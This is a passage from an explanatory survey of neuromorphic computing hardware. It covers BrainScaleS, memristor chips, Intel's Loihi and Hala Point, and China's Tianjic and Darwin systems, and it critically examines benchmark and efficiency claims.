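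Heinemann and Schemmel propose linking the chips directly through small routing chips, in a design that can address at least 1,024 BrainScaleS-2 chips. So far they have tested it only in simulation. They also identify a lasting handicap in the analogue circuits, which do not benefit from newer manufacturing processes as the digital processors beside them do, because their area does not shrink in the same way. GPUs have gained much of their speed from that shrinkage.

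### No two circuits behave alike

Transistors built to the same design always differ slightly, and engineers call the resulting differences between circuits device mismatch. The integrate-and-fire neuron in the worked example has a threshold 20 millivolts above rest, so it fires when an input would settle its voltage at 21 millivolts above rest. If the circuit's leak is 10% stronger, the same input settles the voltage at 19.1 millivolts above rest, and the neuron does not fire.

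The Heidelberg group reduces mismatch by calibration. For each neuron, software tries a range of control settings, measures the response and stores a curve that converts a target value into the right setting. After calibration, time constants on the first machine still varied by about 10% between neurons, mostly because the chip stores analogue settings slightly differently each time. On BrainScaleS-2 the remaining variation is around 5%.

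The weights of a network trained in software are right only if every neuron is the same. TrueNorth's users did not have this problem, since IBM's simulator matched the chip spike for spike. An exact simulator of an analogue chip would require measuring every circuit on it.

### Training with the chip in the loop

Schmitt and colleagues tested how much this matters on part of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They kept only five digits (0, 1, 4, 6 and 7) and shrank the images to 10 by 10 pixels. Their network had 100 inputs, two layers of 15 neurons and five outputs, one for each digit. Trained in software with ordinary deep-learning units, it classified 97% of the test images correctly. When the team rounded the weights to 4 bits and loaded them onto the wafer, using 14 chips and 3,700 synapses, accuracy fell to 72%.

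They recovered most of the loss by continuing the training with the hardware included, in a cycle of three steps:

1. The wafer classifies a batch of 1,200 images, and the computer records how often each neuron fires.
2. The computer treats these firing rates as the outputs of the ordinary network, compares the result with the right answers and uses backpropagation to work out how each weight should change.
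3. The computer rounds the new weights and writes them to the wafer.

After several tens of cycles, accuracy reached 95%. The method works because the error comes from the real circuits, so the changes counteract the effects of the circuits' faults. The calculated changes need only point in roughly the right direction. The weights moved very little, but they now suit one particular set of circuits, so a user can't copy them to another chip and expect the same accuracy.

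The drop to 72% came partly from mismatch and partly from converting ordinary units into spiking ones and rounding the weights. Cramer and colleagues isolated the effect of mismatch on BrainScaleS-2 by deliberately giving each neuron random time constants and a random threshold, then training the network as if all the neurons were identical. Accuracy hardly changed until the spread in these values reached 30%, well beyond the mismatch of an uncalibrated chip. Mismatch therefore seems to be solved for networks of this size, as long as each chip gets its own training.

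### Speed and energy on handwritten digits

Two experiments on single BrainScaleS-2 chips used all ten MNIST digits at 16 by 16 pixels, with 256 inputs, 246 hidden neurons and ten outputs. In *Fast and energy-efficient neuromorphic deep learning with first-spike times* (Göltz, Kriener and colleagues, 2019), each neuron encodes information in the time of its first spike, and the first output neuron to fire gives the answer. The team derived a formula for a neuron's first spike time, so they could calculate exactly how each weight affects it and use backpropagation. Cramer and colleagues recorded the membrane voltages as well as the spikes. Like IBM's team with TrueNorth, they used a surrogate gradient, which treats a neuron near its threshold as if it responded gradually.

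| | First-spike method | Surrogate gradients | NVIDIA P100 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.9% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Time to an answer | under 10 µs | 8 µs | not given |
| Images per second | 20,800 | 85,000 | 125,000 |
| Energy per image | 8.4 µJ | 2.4 µJ | 852 µJ |

The GPU figures come from Göltz and colleagues, who ran a larger convolutional network on full-size images. The GPU therefore did more work and gave more accurate results, and it reached its speed by processing many images in parallel. BrainScaleS-2 handles one image at a time, which suits a device that has to react immediately.

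The energy figures for BrainScaleS-2 cover only the chip, which drew about 0.2 watts. Ilmberger and Schemmel report that the 24 control boards in their system need about 400 watts, or 17 watts per chip. Adding one board's power to the surrogate-gradient result raises the energy per image from 2.4 to about 200 microjoules. The boards date from the wafer machine and were not designed to save energy, so a commercial product could use much less. But the table shows the efficiency of the analogue circuits, which no complete BrainScaleS system has matched.

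Cramer and colleagues also trained a network to recognise spoken digits in English and German, 20 classes in total. It reached 80.6% accuracy on the chip, against 79.9% for the same network in software. Without variations added to the training data, the chip's lead was larger, at 76.2% against 71.2%. The team suggests that the chip's electrical noise stopped the network from memorising its training examples.

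The networks used for these tasks are tiny compared with current AI models. The digit network has about 65,000 weights, and because each weight takes two synapses, it fills almost the whole chip. IBM's Granite model, which needed 84 NorthPole cards, has about 120,000 times as many weights and is itself small for a language model. *Scalable Network Emulation on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) handles larger networks by splitting them into parts that run separately, and applies this method to satellite photographs from the EuroSAT collection. Splitting helps with networks that pass signals in one direction, but it loses some of the speed gained by running every neuron at once.

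In all these digit and speech experiments, a conventional computer calculated the weight changes. Schmitt and colleagues noted in 2017 that the hardware therefore sped up only the running of trained networks, not the training itself. They saw moving training onto the chip as potentially the most rewarding challenge, and BrainScaleS-2 includes processors for this purpose.

### Memristors and drift

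BrainScaleS stores its weights digitally, and each synapse needs several transistors. A memristor could do the same job with a much smaller device. Its resistance depends on the current that has passed through it and stays the same when the power is off (Zheng and Valov, 2026, *利用物理特性实现存内计算*, the Chinese version of a commentary in *Science*). In phase-change memristors, heat switches a material between a crystalline state, which conducts well, and a disordered state, which conducts badly. Mixtures of the two give intermediate resistances, so one device can hold a weight with several levels. A grid of these devices can multiply by all its weights at once, as in-memory designs do.

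The largest such chips are bigger than BrainScaleS-2. NeuRRAM, which an American team presented in 2022, has 3 million memristor cells, according to Quanta Magazine (2022). Other systems are still slow laboratory set-ups. In *Scaled Hippocampus-inspired Neural Networks on Neuromorphic Memristive Hardware* (2026), one spiking-network experiment took ten days, partly because the equipment waited a tenth of a second between readings.

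Memristors suffer from mismatch and also from drift, a slow change in the stored value. *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) models it with a power law:

G(t) = G₀ · (t/t₀)^(−ν)

G is the conductance at time t after programming, G₀ is its value at a reference time t₀, and ν sets the speed of the drift. That model uses a ν of 0.005. With a reference time of one second, a device then loses 5.5% of its conductance in a day and 8.3% in a year. With ν at 0.05, it would lose 43% in a day.

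Drift is hard to correct when devices drift at different rates. If they all drifted by the same proportion, a circuit could compensate by amplifying the output. Designers usually represent a weight as the difference between two conductances, so that it can be negative. For example, a weight of 2 might be stored as 20 minus 18 units. If the first conductance falls by 5% and the second by 2%, the weight falls to 1.36, about a third less. Retraining with the chip in the loop corrects the errors present at the time, but drift keeps adding new ones. Some groups are looking for materials that avoid drift, as Tang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Drift-free memory material for wide-temperature neuromorphic computing*.

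### The Peking University chip

In July 2026 a team under Yang Yuchao at Peking University published a phase-change chip in *Science* that makes use of drift. The chip reconstructs the folded surface of a person's cortex from a brain scan. A small pre-trained neural network determines how a closed surface should move, and a solver moves it in many short steps until it fits the scan. Ordinary solvers choose the length of each step by trial and error, which takes many memory transfers.

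On the Peking chip, a memristor's conductance represents the step length. Electrical pulses set the starting value, and the device then drifts predictably, so the chip gets the new step length without calculating it. If the error is too large, the chip sends the pulses again. Zheng and Valov report 2.12 milliseconds for one iteration, with a maximum error of 10⁻⁷.

The university announced this as the first chip to match the speed of the human brain, in *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026). The claim is based on the chip's delay of a few milliseconds, compared with tens of milliseconds for signals in the cortex. However, the chip calculates the shape of a brain and does not simulate its activity.

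Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, reported that the chip reconstructs a surface in less than half a second, 50 to 478 times faster than an NVIDIA A100. The half-second and the 478 belong to different settings. The timings that Maier (2026) gives in *Turning a Flaw into Feature* show how the advantage depends on the permitted error:

| Permitted error | A100 GPU | Peking chip | Advantage |
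|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest, 10⁻⁷ | about 21 s | 0.426 s | about 50 times |
| Loosest, 10⁻¹ | about 1.8 s | 0.0038 s | about 470 times |

A surgeon who wanted an accurate surface would get a gain nearer 50-fold, which is still large. Maier adds that the chip's times combine hardware measurements with a simulation of the rest of the system, so nobody has timed a complete machine doing the task. The A100 is also poorly suited to this network. The network's largest weight grid is 128 by 128, which occupies only a small part of a GPU built for huge batches. Each step must also wait for the one before, so the GPU cannot spread the steps over its many arithmetic units.

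Peking University also compared the chip with specialised chips for the same kind of calculation. The chip was 3.8 to 36 times faster and used 12 to 25 times less power. This comparison is better evidence for the design because it excludes the GPU's disadvantage on small problems. But it covers only one kind of calculation with a small, fixed network, and it does not show how the chip would run a language model or learn anything new. Zheng and Valov also leave open whether the controlled drift stays reliable over a wider range of temperatures and how much error would build up over long use.

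## Intel's Loihi chips and the Hala Point system

Intel published the design of its first neuromorphic chip, Loihi, in 2018. Like TrueNorth, it is fully digital, but its synapses can change while the chip runs, and users can write the rules for those changes. By 2021, Intel had lent the chip to more than 100 outside research groups and encouraged them to compare it with ordinary processors.

### How Loihi works

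*Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi* (Davies, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes a chip with 128 cores. Each core runs 1,024 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, for 131,072 in all, and stores its synapses in 128 kilobytes of its own memory. A weight can take from one to nine bits, so users can choose between many coarse synapses and fewer precise ones. Each synapse can delay a spike by up to 63 time steps.

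Loihi, like TrueNorth, has no central clock. Each circuit passes on its result as soon as the result is ready, and circuits that receive nothing stay idle. The neuron model still advances in time steps, so the cores exchange messages at the end of each step to confirm they have finished. No core begins the next step until all are done. When a core falls behind, Loihi waits for it, whereas SpiNNaker drops spikes. Waiting makes Loihi's results repeatable, but steps with many spikes take longer.

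To use on-chip learning, a researcher writes a short program that sets how each synapse changes. The program can use the recent spikes of the two neurons the synapse connects, an extra number stored at the synapse, and a reward signal from elsewhere on the chip. Researchers can implement spike-timing-dependent plasticity and many other rules this way, including some that strengthen a synapse only if a reward follows.

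Intel built systems of several sizes, from a USB stick with two chips to Pohoiki Springs, a rack-mounted box that held 768 chips and 100 million neurons and typically drew less than 300 watts.

### Where Loihi beat ordinary processors

Davies and colleagues, all at Intel, collected the results in 2021. In many of the tests, they compared hardware by energy-delay product, the energy a task uses multiplied by the time it takes. This measure makes advantages look large, because a chip that uses a tenth of the energy and a tenth of the time scores 100 times better.

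| Task | Baseline | Loihi's result |
|---|---|---|
| Describing an image with as few features as possible | FISTA program on an Intel Core i7-4790 | up to about 100,000 times faster, with a million times less energy |
| Finding the shortest path through a network | Dial's algorithm on an Intel Xeon Gold 6136 | over 100 times faster, except on the smallest networks |
| Filling a 20 × 20 Latin square | CBC solver on an Intel Core i7-9700K | 44 times faster, with 2,790 times less energy |
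| Finding the most similar items in a database | exhaustive search on a CPU | 685 times better energy-delay product |
| Reading handwritten digits pixel by pixel | a GPU | 60,000 times better energy-delay product, or 37 times if the GPU batches |
| Steering a robot without a map | a GPU for small devices | 83 times better energy-delay product, at similar speed |
| Correcting a robot arm's movements | a CPU and a GPU | CPU used 4.6 times the power and GPU 43 times |
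| Recognising gestures | TrueNorth | 50 times better energy-delay product |

The shortest-path program is fast because its spikes travel along all the roads on a map at once, while a conventional program has to work through them in order. Each place is a neuron, and each road is a synapse whose delay equals the road's length. Suppose the road from A to B has length 2, B to C has length 3, and a direct road from A to C has length 6. To find the shortest route from A to C, the program makes neuron C fire. Its spike reaches B after 3 steps and A, by way of B, after 5, before the direct spike arrives at step 6. The first spike to reach a neuron has always taken the shortest route. A learning rule marks the synapse that it used, and an ordinary processor later reads off the path.

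In the image-description test, each neuron represents one visual feature. Active neurons inhibit others with overlapping features until only a few remain active, which together represent the image. This also suits Loihi, because most neurons fall silent and the chip stops using energy on them, while a GPU cannot easily skip scattered silent neurons.

These are large gains on problems that suit the chip, and the baselines make some of them look larger. In the image test, FISTA did not use the repeated structure of the image features, although Davies and colleagues found that this would have made little difference to its speed. Loihi stopped within about 1% of the best answer, and FISTA can get much closer given time. The energy figures for both Loihi and FISTA exclude idle power. For the Latin square, a grid in which no number appears twice in a row or column, the CPU ran a general-purpose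 solver. The test compares two ways of searching, and neither is the quickest way to get a Latin square. All 400 cells were free, so a person could fill the grid by writing 1 to 20 in the top row and shifting the numbers one place in each row below.

Loading a network of a million places onto Loihi for the path search can take hours, so the method is worthwhile only for someone who searches the same map many times. In the database test, Davies and colleagues acknowledge that on any single measure, such as speed or accuracy, some other program beat Loihi. Its advantage was combining a three-millisecond response with low power and the ability to add new items immediately.

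### Why ordinary deep networks gained little

Davies and colleagues reported "modest if any benefit" from running conventional feed-forward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output, on Loihi. They wrote that many people wrongly assume such chips exist to speed up standard deep learning. They had compared Loihi with CPUs, GPUs and Intel's Movidius Neural Compute Stick, a low-power accelerator for neural networks, on several of these networks, including ones that recognised spoken keywords, classified small photographs and outlined cells in microscope images. When every machine handled one input at a time, Loihi used less energy on almost all the tasks, by up to 100 times. It matched the others' speed on small networks but was much slower on large ones, so the large networks had a worse energy-delay product (energy used multiplied by time taken) on Loihi.

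The main reason is how these networks represented numbers. Researchers had trained them as ordinary networks, then converted them by replacing each unit's output with a firing rate. A neuron that fires at most once per time step needs up to 15 steps to express a four-bit number and up to 255 for an eight-bit one, with each extra bit doubling the time. Loihi therefore processes a stream of spikes for a number that an ordinary chip handles in one multiply-accumulate. Deeper networks need even more steps because errors in the rates build up from layer to layer.

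Large networks also have to span multiple chips, and Loihi's links between chips carry about a thirtieth of the traffic its internal links do. A single synaptic event uses more energy on Loihi than a multiply-accumulate does on a specialised deep-learning chip, because supporting sparse, irregular connections takes more energy than skipping the multiplication saves.

Loihi did better with networks that researchers had trained from the start as spiking networks, using backpropagation on ordinary computers. This training can find patterns that carry information in the timing of a few spikes. The handwritten-digit network in the table was trained this way and is also recurrent, meaning that its neurons feed signals back to one another. Loihi's advantage over the GPU on this network fell from 60,000-fold to 37-fold when the GPU could process many images together, so most of the advantage came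 from giving the GPU one image at a time.

### Learning ten smells

Almost every result so far used fixed weights or a learning rule for a narrow purpose, such as marking a path. The best-known test of Loihi's ability to learn from its surroundings concerned smell. Imam and Cleland (2019), in *Rapid online learning and robust recall in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*, built a network modelled on the olfactory bulb, the part of a mammal's brain that first processes smells. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2020.

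The researchers used existing recordings of ten gases, including ammonia, methane and toluene, from 72 chemical sensors in a wind tunnel. Each sample contains one reading from every sensor, all taken at the same moment and rounded to one of 16 levels. Each sensor drives one main neuron, which fires earlier in a short cycle when the reading is stronger, so the order of firing encodes the smell.

The main neurons send spikes to a second group, the interneurons, each of which receives input from about a fifth of the main neurons. When an interneuron fires, a rule strengthens the synapses whose spikes arrived just before and weakens all its others. At first, any six spikes arriving together can trigger an interneuron. Learning turns the interneuron into a detector for one part of the smell. Its strongest synapses grow by a quarter, so five spikes are enough, but only from the neurons that fired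 together for that gas.

Each interneuron then delays the main neuron beside it. A second rule adjusts the delay until it ends at the moment that neuron fired for the learned gas. When the network later receives a damaged version of the smell, the interneurons that detect the intact fragments shift the main neurons' spikes toward the learned timing. This activates more of the right interneurons in the next cycle, and after five cycles the network has usually restored the pattern.

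Imam and Cleland showed the spiking network each gas once. They then replaced 60% of the readings with random values, to imitate other smells in the air, and the network still identified all ten gases. Each recognition took 2.75 milliseconds and 0.43 millijoules on Loihi. An autoencoder, a conventional deep network that learns to restore damaged inputs, needed 3,000 damaged examples of each gas to match the spiking network, though it did better with more. When they trained both networks on toluene and then on acetone, only the autoencoder forgot toluene.

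The spiking network kept its old memories because Imam and Cleland added 360 new interneurons after each gas, and interneurons that had already learned stopped changing. The network therefore grows with each gas it learns, reaching 3,600 interneurons for ten gases. They switched learning off during the tests, so the time and energy figures cover recognising a gas but not learning one.

### The dispute over the smell test

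Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker (2023) repeated parts of the study and, in *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*, disputed that the network recognised smells at all. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their critique in 2024, with a reply.

Dennler and colleagues first objected that the recordings of each gas also reflected when it was measured, because the sensors' readings drift over time and the gases had been measured in separate batches over nine months. They gave the network readings from 15 seconds into a toluene recording, five seconds before any gas entered the tunnel, and it "recognised" toluene just as well.

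They also pointed out that Imam and Cleland had mostly tested the network on damaged copies of the samples it had learned. Even when 60% of the readings were replaced, the other 40% were exactly the same as in training. The data contained 20 separate releases of most gases. When Dennler and colleagues trained on one release and tested on another, recognition failed, even after they corrected for drift and added no noise.

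Finally, they wrote eight lines of Python that stored the ten samples and picked the one with the most readings identical to the test sample's. This code matched or beat the network's accuracy and ran faster on a laptop than the network did on Loihi.

Moyal, Imam and Cleland (2024) replied that the drift did not matter, because they had taken one sample of each gas and added their own noise to it. They described restoring a damaged pattern as a form of generalisation, and noted that the network had also recognised samples from different moments of the same release. Their stronger criticism was of the eight-line program. It could not reject unknown samples, so it identified all 100 random patterns as known gases, while their network rejected 99. It also failed on all ten gases when they raised every reading by one level, a tiny change. When they rewrote it with a different similarity measure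 and a rejection threshold, it classified only 8.2% of samples correctly.

The reply shows that the program is fragile, but the original benchmark was still easy for a method that only memorises. The 8.2% figure comes from a program that Moyal and colleagues had altered in two ways. The original method would probably have rejected random patterns if it had also required a minimum number of matches. If random readings are spread evenly over the 16 levels, a random pattern would match a stored sample at 4 or 5 of the 72 sensors, while a copy with 60% of its readings replaced would match at about 32.

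Both sides agree that what the network learns from one release of a gas does not carry over to another, which is the limitation that matters most for a practical sensor. Moyal and colleagues attribute this to the sensors, which were spread across the tunnel and received very different concentrations each time, and say that a preprocessing stage they had left out would address part of the problem. They have yet to show the full system recognising a new release. The experiment is good evidence that local learning rules can store a pattern after one exposure without erasing earlier ones, but it is not evidence that Loihi can learn to identify a smell.

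Davies and colleagues, writing before the dispute, considered real-time learning throughout a deep network very far off. They expected backpropagation to remain a tool for training beforehand on stored data. Loihi had adjusted the last layer of a trained network to recognise new gestures, and had adapted a robot arm's control when the arm picked up something heavy, but both are examples of learning in a single layer.

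### Loihi 2 and spikes that carry a value

Intel introduced Loihi 2 in 2021. Each chip has up to a million neurons, about eight times as many as the first Loihi, and up to 120 million synapses. Intel claimed it was up to ten times as fast. Researchers can now program the neuron as well as the learning rule, using arithmetic and branching instructions. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) reports an experiment that used neurons programmed this way to run the image-description method from the 2021 survey on a single chip.

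The graded spike, a message that carries an integer of up to 32 bits, is the change that most affects deep learning. A converted network needed up to 255 time steps to send an eight-bit value, which now takes one message. The synapse has to multiply that value by its weight, so the chip can no longer rely on the simple addition that all-or-nothing spikes allow. Neurons whose value is zero still send nothing, which preserves the other benefit of event-driven computation.

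### Hala Point

In April 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven that it had delivered to Sandia National Laboratories. It contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel compared its neuron capacity to that of an owl's brain.

The comparison is weaker for synapses. Hala Point has about 111 per neuron, fewer than half as many as TrueNorth and far fewer than the roughly 7,000 in the human cortex. Reaching the 100 trillion synapses that DARPA wanted in 2008 would take about 780 Hala Points drawing two megawatts. Hala Point's 128 billion synapses are possible only with very coarse weights. If each core has 128 kilobytes of synapse memory, as the Sandia team reported for its fly-brain simulation, the whole machine has about 18 gigabytes, or just over one bit per synapse. At eight bits each, it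 could store about 18 billion weights, which would fit in less than a quarter of one H100's memory.

Intel also presented Hala Point as an efficient machine for ordinary deep learning, reporting 20 quadrillion operations a second (a tiny fraction of what the clusters that train leading AI models can do) and 15 trillion operations a second per watt. Intel described the test conditions in the small print. It ran a network of 14,784 layers with 2,048 neurons each on random noise, with 90% of the connections removed and neurons that sent a message only 10% of the time. Such a network needs about 1% of the multiplications that the full version would.

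The headline figure seems to include the 99 skipped operations as well. Intel gives the machine's capacity as 380 trillion synaptic operations a second, about a fiftieth of 20 quadrillion. If so, Hala Point carried out about 0.15 trillion real operations a second per watt, roughly three times TrueNorth's figure. Counting skipped operations is reasonable if the smaller network does the same job as the full one. The test network processed random noise instead of performing a task, so the test doesn't show how much accuracy a network would lose without the missing connections and messages.

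### A language model on 24 chips

A year later, researchers from Intel and two universities ran a language model, the kind of network that now dominates AI. The model, described in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), had 370 million weights, about a twentieth as many as the model that IBM ran on NorthPole.

They chose an unusual model that suits the chip. Its main weights take only three values, −c, 0 or c, so it can add or subtract an input instead of multiplying by it. About 35% of the weights are zero, and Loihi 2 skips them. The model also does without attention, the mechanism by which most language models look back over the whole text for each new word. It keeps a running state instead, a list of 1,024 numbers in each of its 24 blocks, and updates it with every token. In simplified form, the update is

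new state = f × old state + (1 − f) × new information

where f, between 0 and 1, sets how much the model keeps. The resemblance to a leaky neuron is close, since both hold a fading record of past input. The state stays the same size however long the text grows, and each core can hold its part of it next to the weights.

Loihi 2 uses whole numbers, so the team rounded the remaining weights to 8 bits and the signals between layers to 16. They replaced two functions that have no whole-number form with small tables and approximations. They also raised a constant that prevents division by zero from a millionth to a thousandth, because the original value would have become zero in the new number format. In tests on a GPU, the adapted model averaged 39.8% on six language benchmarks, against 39.6% before.

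The team put one block on each of 24 chips and compared the system with an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano running two conventional models, with 400 million and 500 million weights. They also ran the original model on an H100. The ranges cover texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens.

| | Loihi 2 | Jetson Orin Nano | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: tokens per second | 41.5 | 12.6–15.4 | 13.2–13.5 |
| Writing: energy per token | 405 mJ | 719–1,200 mJ | 9,800–10,100 mJ |
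| Reading a prompt: tokens per second | 6,632 | 627–3,861 | 11,400–84,600 |
| Reading a prompt: energy per token | 3.7 mJ | 4.4–17.9 mJ | 0.9–6.1 mJ |

Loihi 2 generated text nearly three times as fast as the Jetson and used about half the energy. This is a real result for a research chip, but the two machines ran different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the hardware. The Jetson could not run the software for the three-value model, and it ran the conventional models at 16 bits without the rounding that Loihi 2 required. The larger conventional model also scored much higher, averaging 51.1% on the same benchmarks. The H100 ran the same model as Loihi 2, but generating text for a single user leaves most of the large GPU idle. With long prompts, which keep it busy, the H100 used a quarter of the energy that Loihi 2 did.

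The Loihi 2 figures also exclude the layers that turn words into numbers and back. The team estimated that the output layer alone would need seven more chips, and expected this to use some extra power but have little effect on speed.

Generating text uses over 100 times as much energy per token as processing input, because each new token has to pass through the 24 chips one after another. While one chip works, the other 23 sit idle but still draw power. A test on a single chip had suggested that the whole model would use 59 millijoules per token, a seventh of what the 24-chip system used. Abreu and colleagues expect further work to bring the 24-chip system close to that estimate.

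The model's weights stayed fixed throughout the 2025 experiment, which did not use Loihi 2's ability to learn. When Intel announced Hala Point, it said it expected the research to lead to language models that learn continuously from new data. Such models would also change after their developers had tested them.

### Physics at Sandia

Sandia has used Loihi 2 mainly for scientific computing. *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) applies it to the finite element method, a standard way for engineers to calculate how a bridge bends or how heat spreads through an engine. They divide the object into many small pieces and write an equation for each. Each piece affects only the pieces it touches, so nearly all the coefficients in this very large set of equations are zero. Ordinary processors spend much of their time on such problems fetching scattered numbers from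 memory. On Loihi 2, the links between neighbouring pieces can be stored as synapses beside the neurons that use them.

Researchers have also calculated heat flow on neuromorphic chips with random walks. For a metal rod with one end at 0 degrees and the other at 100, a program can find the temperature a quarter of the way from the cold end by releasing many imaginary walkers there. Each walker steps left or right at random until it reaches an end. About a quarter of them finish at the hot end, so the temperature is 25 degrees. Each walker moves independently and needs almost no memory, which suits a chip with thousands of small cores that can generate random numbers. Davies and colleagues list such a solver that ran on both Loihi and TrueNorth, and Sandia has since worked on random walks with its SpiNNaker2 machine.

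The physics work extends what these chips can compute, but the evidence for a practical advantage is weaker than for the tasks in the 2021 survey. In its account of the two machines, Sandia National Laboratories' *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab* reports a measured speed-up for only one application on Loihi 2, the simulation of the fly's brain.

### Intel's position in 2026

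In mid-2026, five years after launching Loihi 2, Intel still presented it as its current chip on its main neuromorphic computing page, *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*. Intel offers the chip to members of its research community and expects commercial products in "the coming years", the same phrase it used when it announced Hala Point.

In 2021, Davies and colleagues gave an economic reason for the slow progress. Loihi stores its weights in on-chip memory, which costs about 100 times as much per bit as a separate memory chip. They expected the first products to be for sensors and small robots that need only a few million weights, where the cost matters little. For large models, they thought the cost would confine the technology to a high-end niche until manufacturers found cheaper on-chip memory.

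## China's Tianjic, Darwin and SpikingBrain

Chinese researchers have worked on most of the ideas in this field, from memristors on a Peking University chip to spiking language models. In 2019 a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing made the cover of *Nature* with Tianjic, a chip that steered a riderless bicycle. Zhejiang University in Hangzhou has since joined hundreds of its Darwin chips into one machine. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences have converted ordinary language models into spiking ones called SpikingBrain.

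### Tianjic and the bicycle

In *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture* (2019), Luping Shi's team at Tsinghua argued that a split in AI research was slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could in principle perform any task a human can. Computer scientists mostly used ordinary neural networks, while neuroscientists preferred spiking ones, and the two approaches ran on incompatible hardware.

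Conventional and spiking neural networks both weight their incoming signals and add them up, but they differ in what they do with the sum. One chip can therefore use much of the same circuitry for both. Tianjic has many small cores built from reconfigurable blocks, so it can run both kinds of network at the same time.

To demonstrate this, the team mounted a single chip on a bicycle. The chip detected and followed a person, obeyed voice commands, avoided obstacles and kept the bicycle upright, all in real time. Balancing is a demanding test of speed because a bicycle falls over if the correction comes late. The ride showed that one chip could run several very different networks together, fast enough to control a vehicle. It could not show that ordinary and spiking networks achieve more together than either does alone, and performing five chosen functions is not evidence of more general ability.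 The University of California, Santa Barbara, where one of the designers worked, called the demonstration a proof of concept in *Combined Intelligence* (2021).

Shi's team wrote only that it expected the work to "stimulate AGI development" by leading to more general hardware. Even so, TechNode (2019) called the claim "probably overblown", and MIT Technology Review's *This autonomous bicycle shows China's rising AI chip expertise* called it "a bit bold". The claim has held up poorly because it relied on the assumption that researchers needed a special chip to combine the two approaches. GPUs already ran both kinds of network, as the 2018 simulation of the cortical microcircuit had shown. The language models that have since made AI much more general are ordinary networks trained on GPUs, and their progress did not depend on a hybrid chip.

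### Darwin3 and the Darwin Monkey

Zhejiang University's engineers have concentrated on scale. Their third-generation chip, Darwin3, first worked in December 2022. *Darwin3* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes the chip as a grid of 24 by 24 nodes. One node is a small conventional processor that manages the chip. The other 575 are neuron cores with about 4,100 neurons each, for a total of up to 2.35 million neurons, more than twice as many as Loihi 2.

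Darwin3 is programmable and can learn on the chip. Its ten main instructions cover the operations that spiking networks repeat constantly. One updates a membrane potential and another produces a spike. A third changes a synapse's weight by a product of quantities that the user selects, such as the recent activity of the two neurons it connects and a reward signal. Researchers can use this third instruction to write spike-timing-dependent plasticity and many of its variants.

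The designers also compressed the lists of connections between neurons. This helps most with convolutional networks, whose filters repeat the same pattern of connections across an image. It reduced the memory these networks needed by a factor of 6.8 to 200.

In August 2025 the university unveiled the Darwin Monkey, a computer with 960 Darwin3 chips. It has more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses and typically draws about 2,000 watts, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* compares its scale to that of a macaque's brain and reports that its builders hope it will be a step towards AGI, as Shi's team had hoped of its own work six years earlier.

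The comparison with a monkey holds at best for the number of neurons. The machine has about 50 synapses per neuron. At the 7,000 per neuron typical of human cortex, its synapses would be enough for only 14 million neurons. Intel's Hala Point has about half as many neurons but more synapses. The claim that the machine is the largest is also debatable, because the SpiNNaker2 machine in Dresden has an announced capacity of more than twice as many neurons.

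Live Science reports that the team ran a DeepSeek language model on the Darwin Monkey and simulated the brains of zebrafish and mice. The published figure of 2,000 watts is the whole machine's typical power draw. Calculating the energy used by a task would also require its running time, and judging efficiency would require running the same task on a GPU. The announcement therefore supports claims about the machine's size and power, but not its efficiency.

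### DarwinWafer

The Zhejiang group has published better energy measurements for a smaller system. Engineers usually connect neuromorphic chips through circuit boards. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *DarwinWafer* that these links are orders of magnitude worse in speed, capacity and energy use than connections inside a chip. The delays can also disturb learning rules that depend on spike timing. BrainScaleS avoided the problem by leaving a wafer of chips uncut. The Zhejiang team instead tested separate Darwin3 chips and mounted 64 good ones on a 30-centimetre silicon wafer that contains only wiring.

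The main difficulty was that the wafer and the materials around it expand by different amounts when heated, so the assembly warps during manufacture and no longer lies flat on a circuit board. The team pressed the assembly against an array of spring-loaded pins, which compensate for the differences in height and allow engineers to remove the wafer for repairs.

DarwinWafer has 150 million neurons and 6.4 billion synapses. In tests it drew 99.7 watts, and no chip was hotter than 36 °C. Zhu and colleagues measured 4.9 picojoules per synaptic operation on synthetic benchmarks, which are written to load the hardware heavily rather than do a useful task. TrueNorth used about 22 picojoules, and Hala Point's published speed and maximum power imply about 6.8. Zhu and colleagues also give an efficiency of 0.64 trillion operations a second per watt, which would mean 1.6 picojoules per operation. The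 4.9 figure is safer because the efficiency figure matches the wafer's peak speed divided by its typical power.

The team also simulated animal brains on the system. One chip ran two simulated zebrafish brains, each with 70,000 neurons and 640,000 synapses. A simulated mouse brain with 9.5 million neurons and 500 million synapses took 32 chips. Those chips have a nominal capacity of 75 million neurons and 3.2 billion synapses, so the simulation used about an eighth of the neuron capacity and a sixth of the synapse capacity.

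Zhu and colleagues judged these simulations by comparing the connectivity of each simulated brain with biological data. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same rank order, was 0.896 for the zebrafish and 0.645 for the mouse. This measures how well the wiring was preserved on the chip. It does not test predictions of the animal's behaviour, such as those Shiu's team made with the fruit fly's connectome. Zhu's team gave no separate energy figure for either simulation.

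### SpikingBrain: converting a language model

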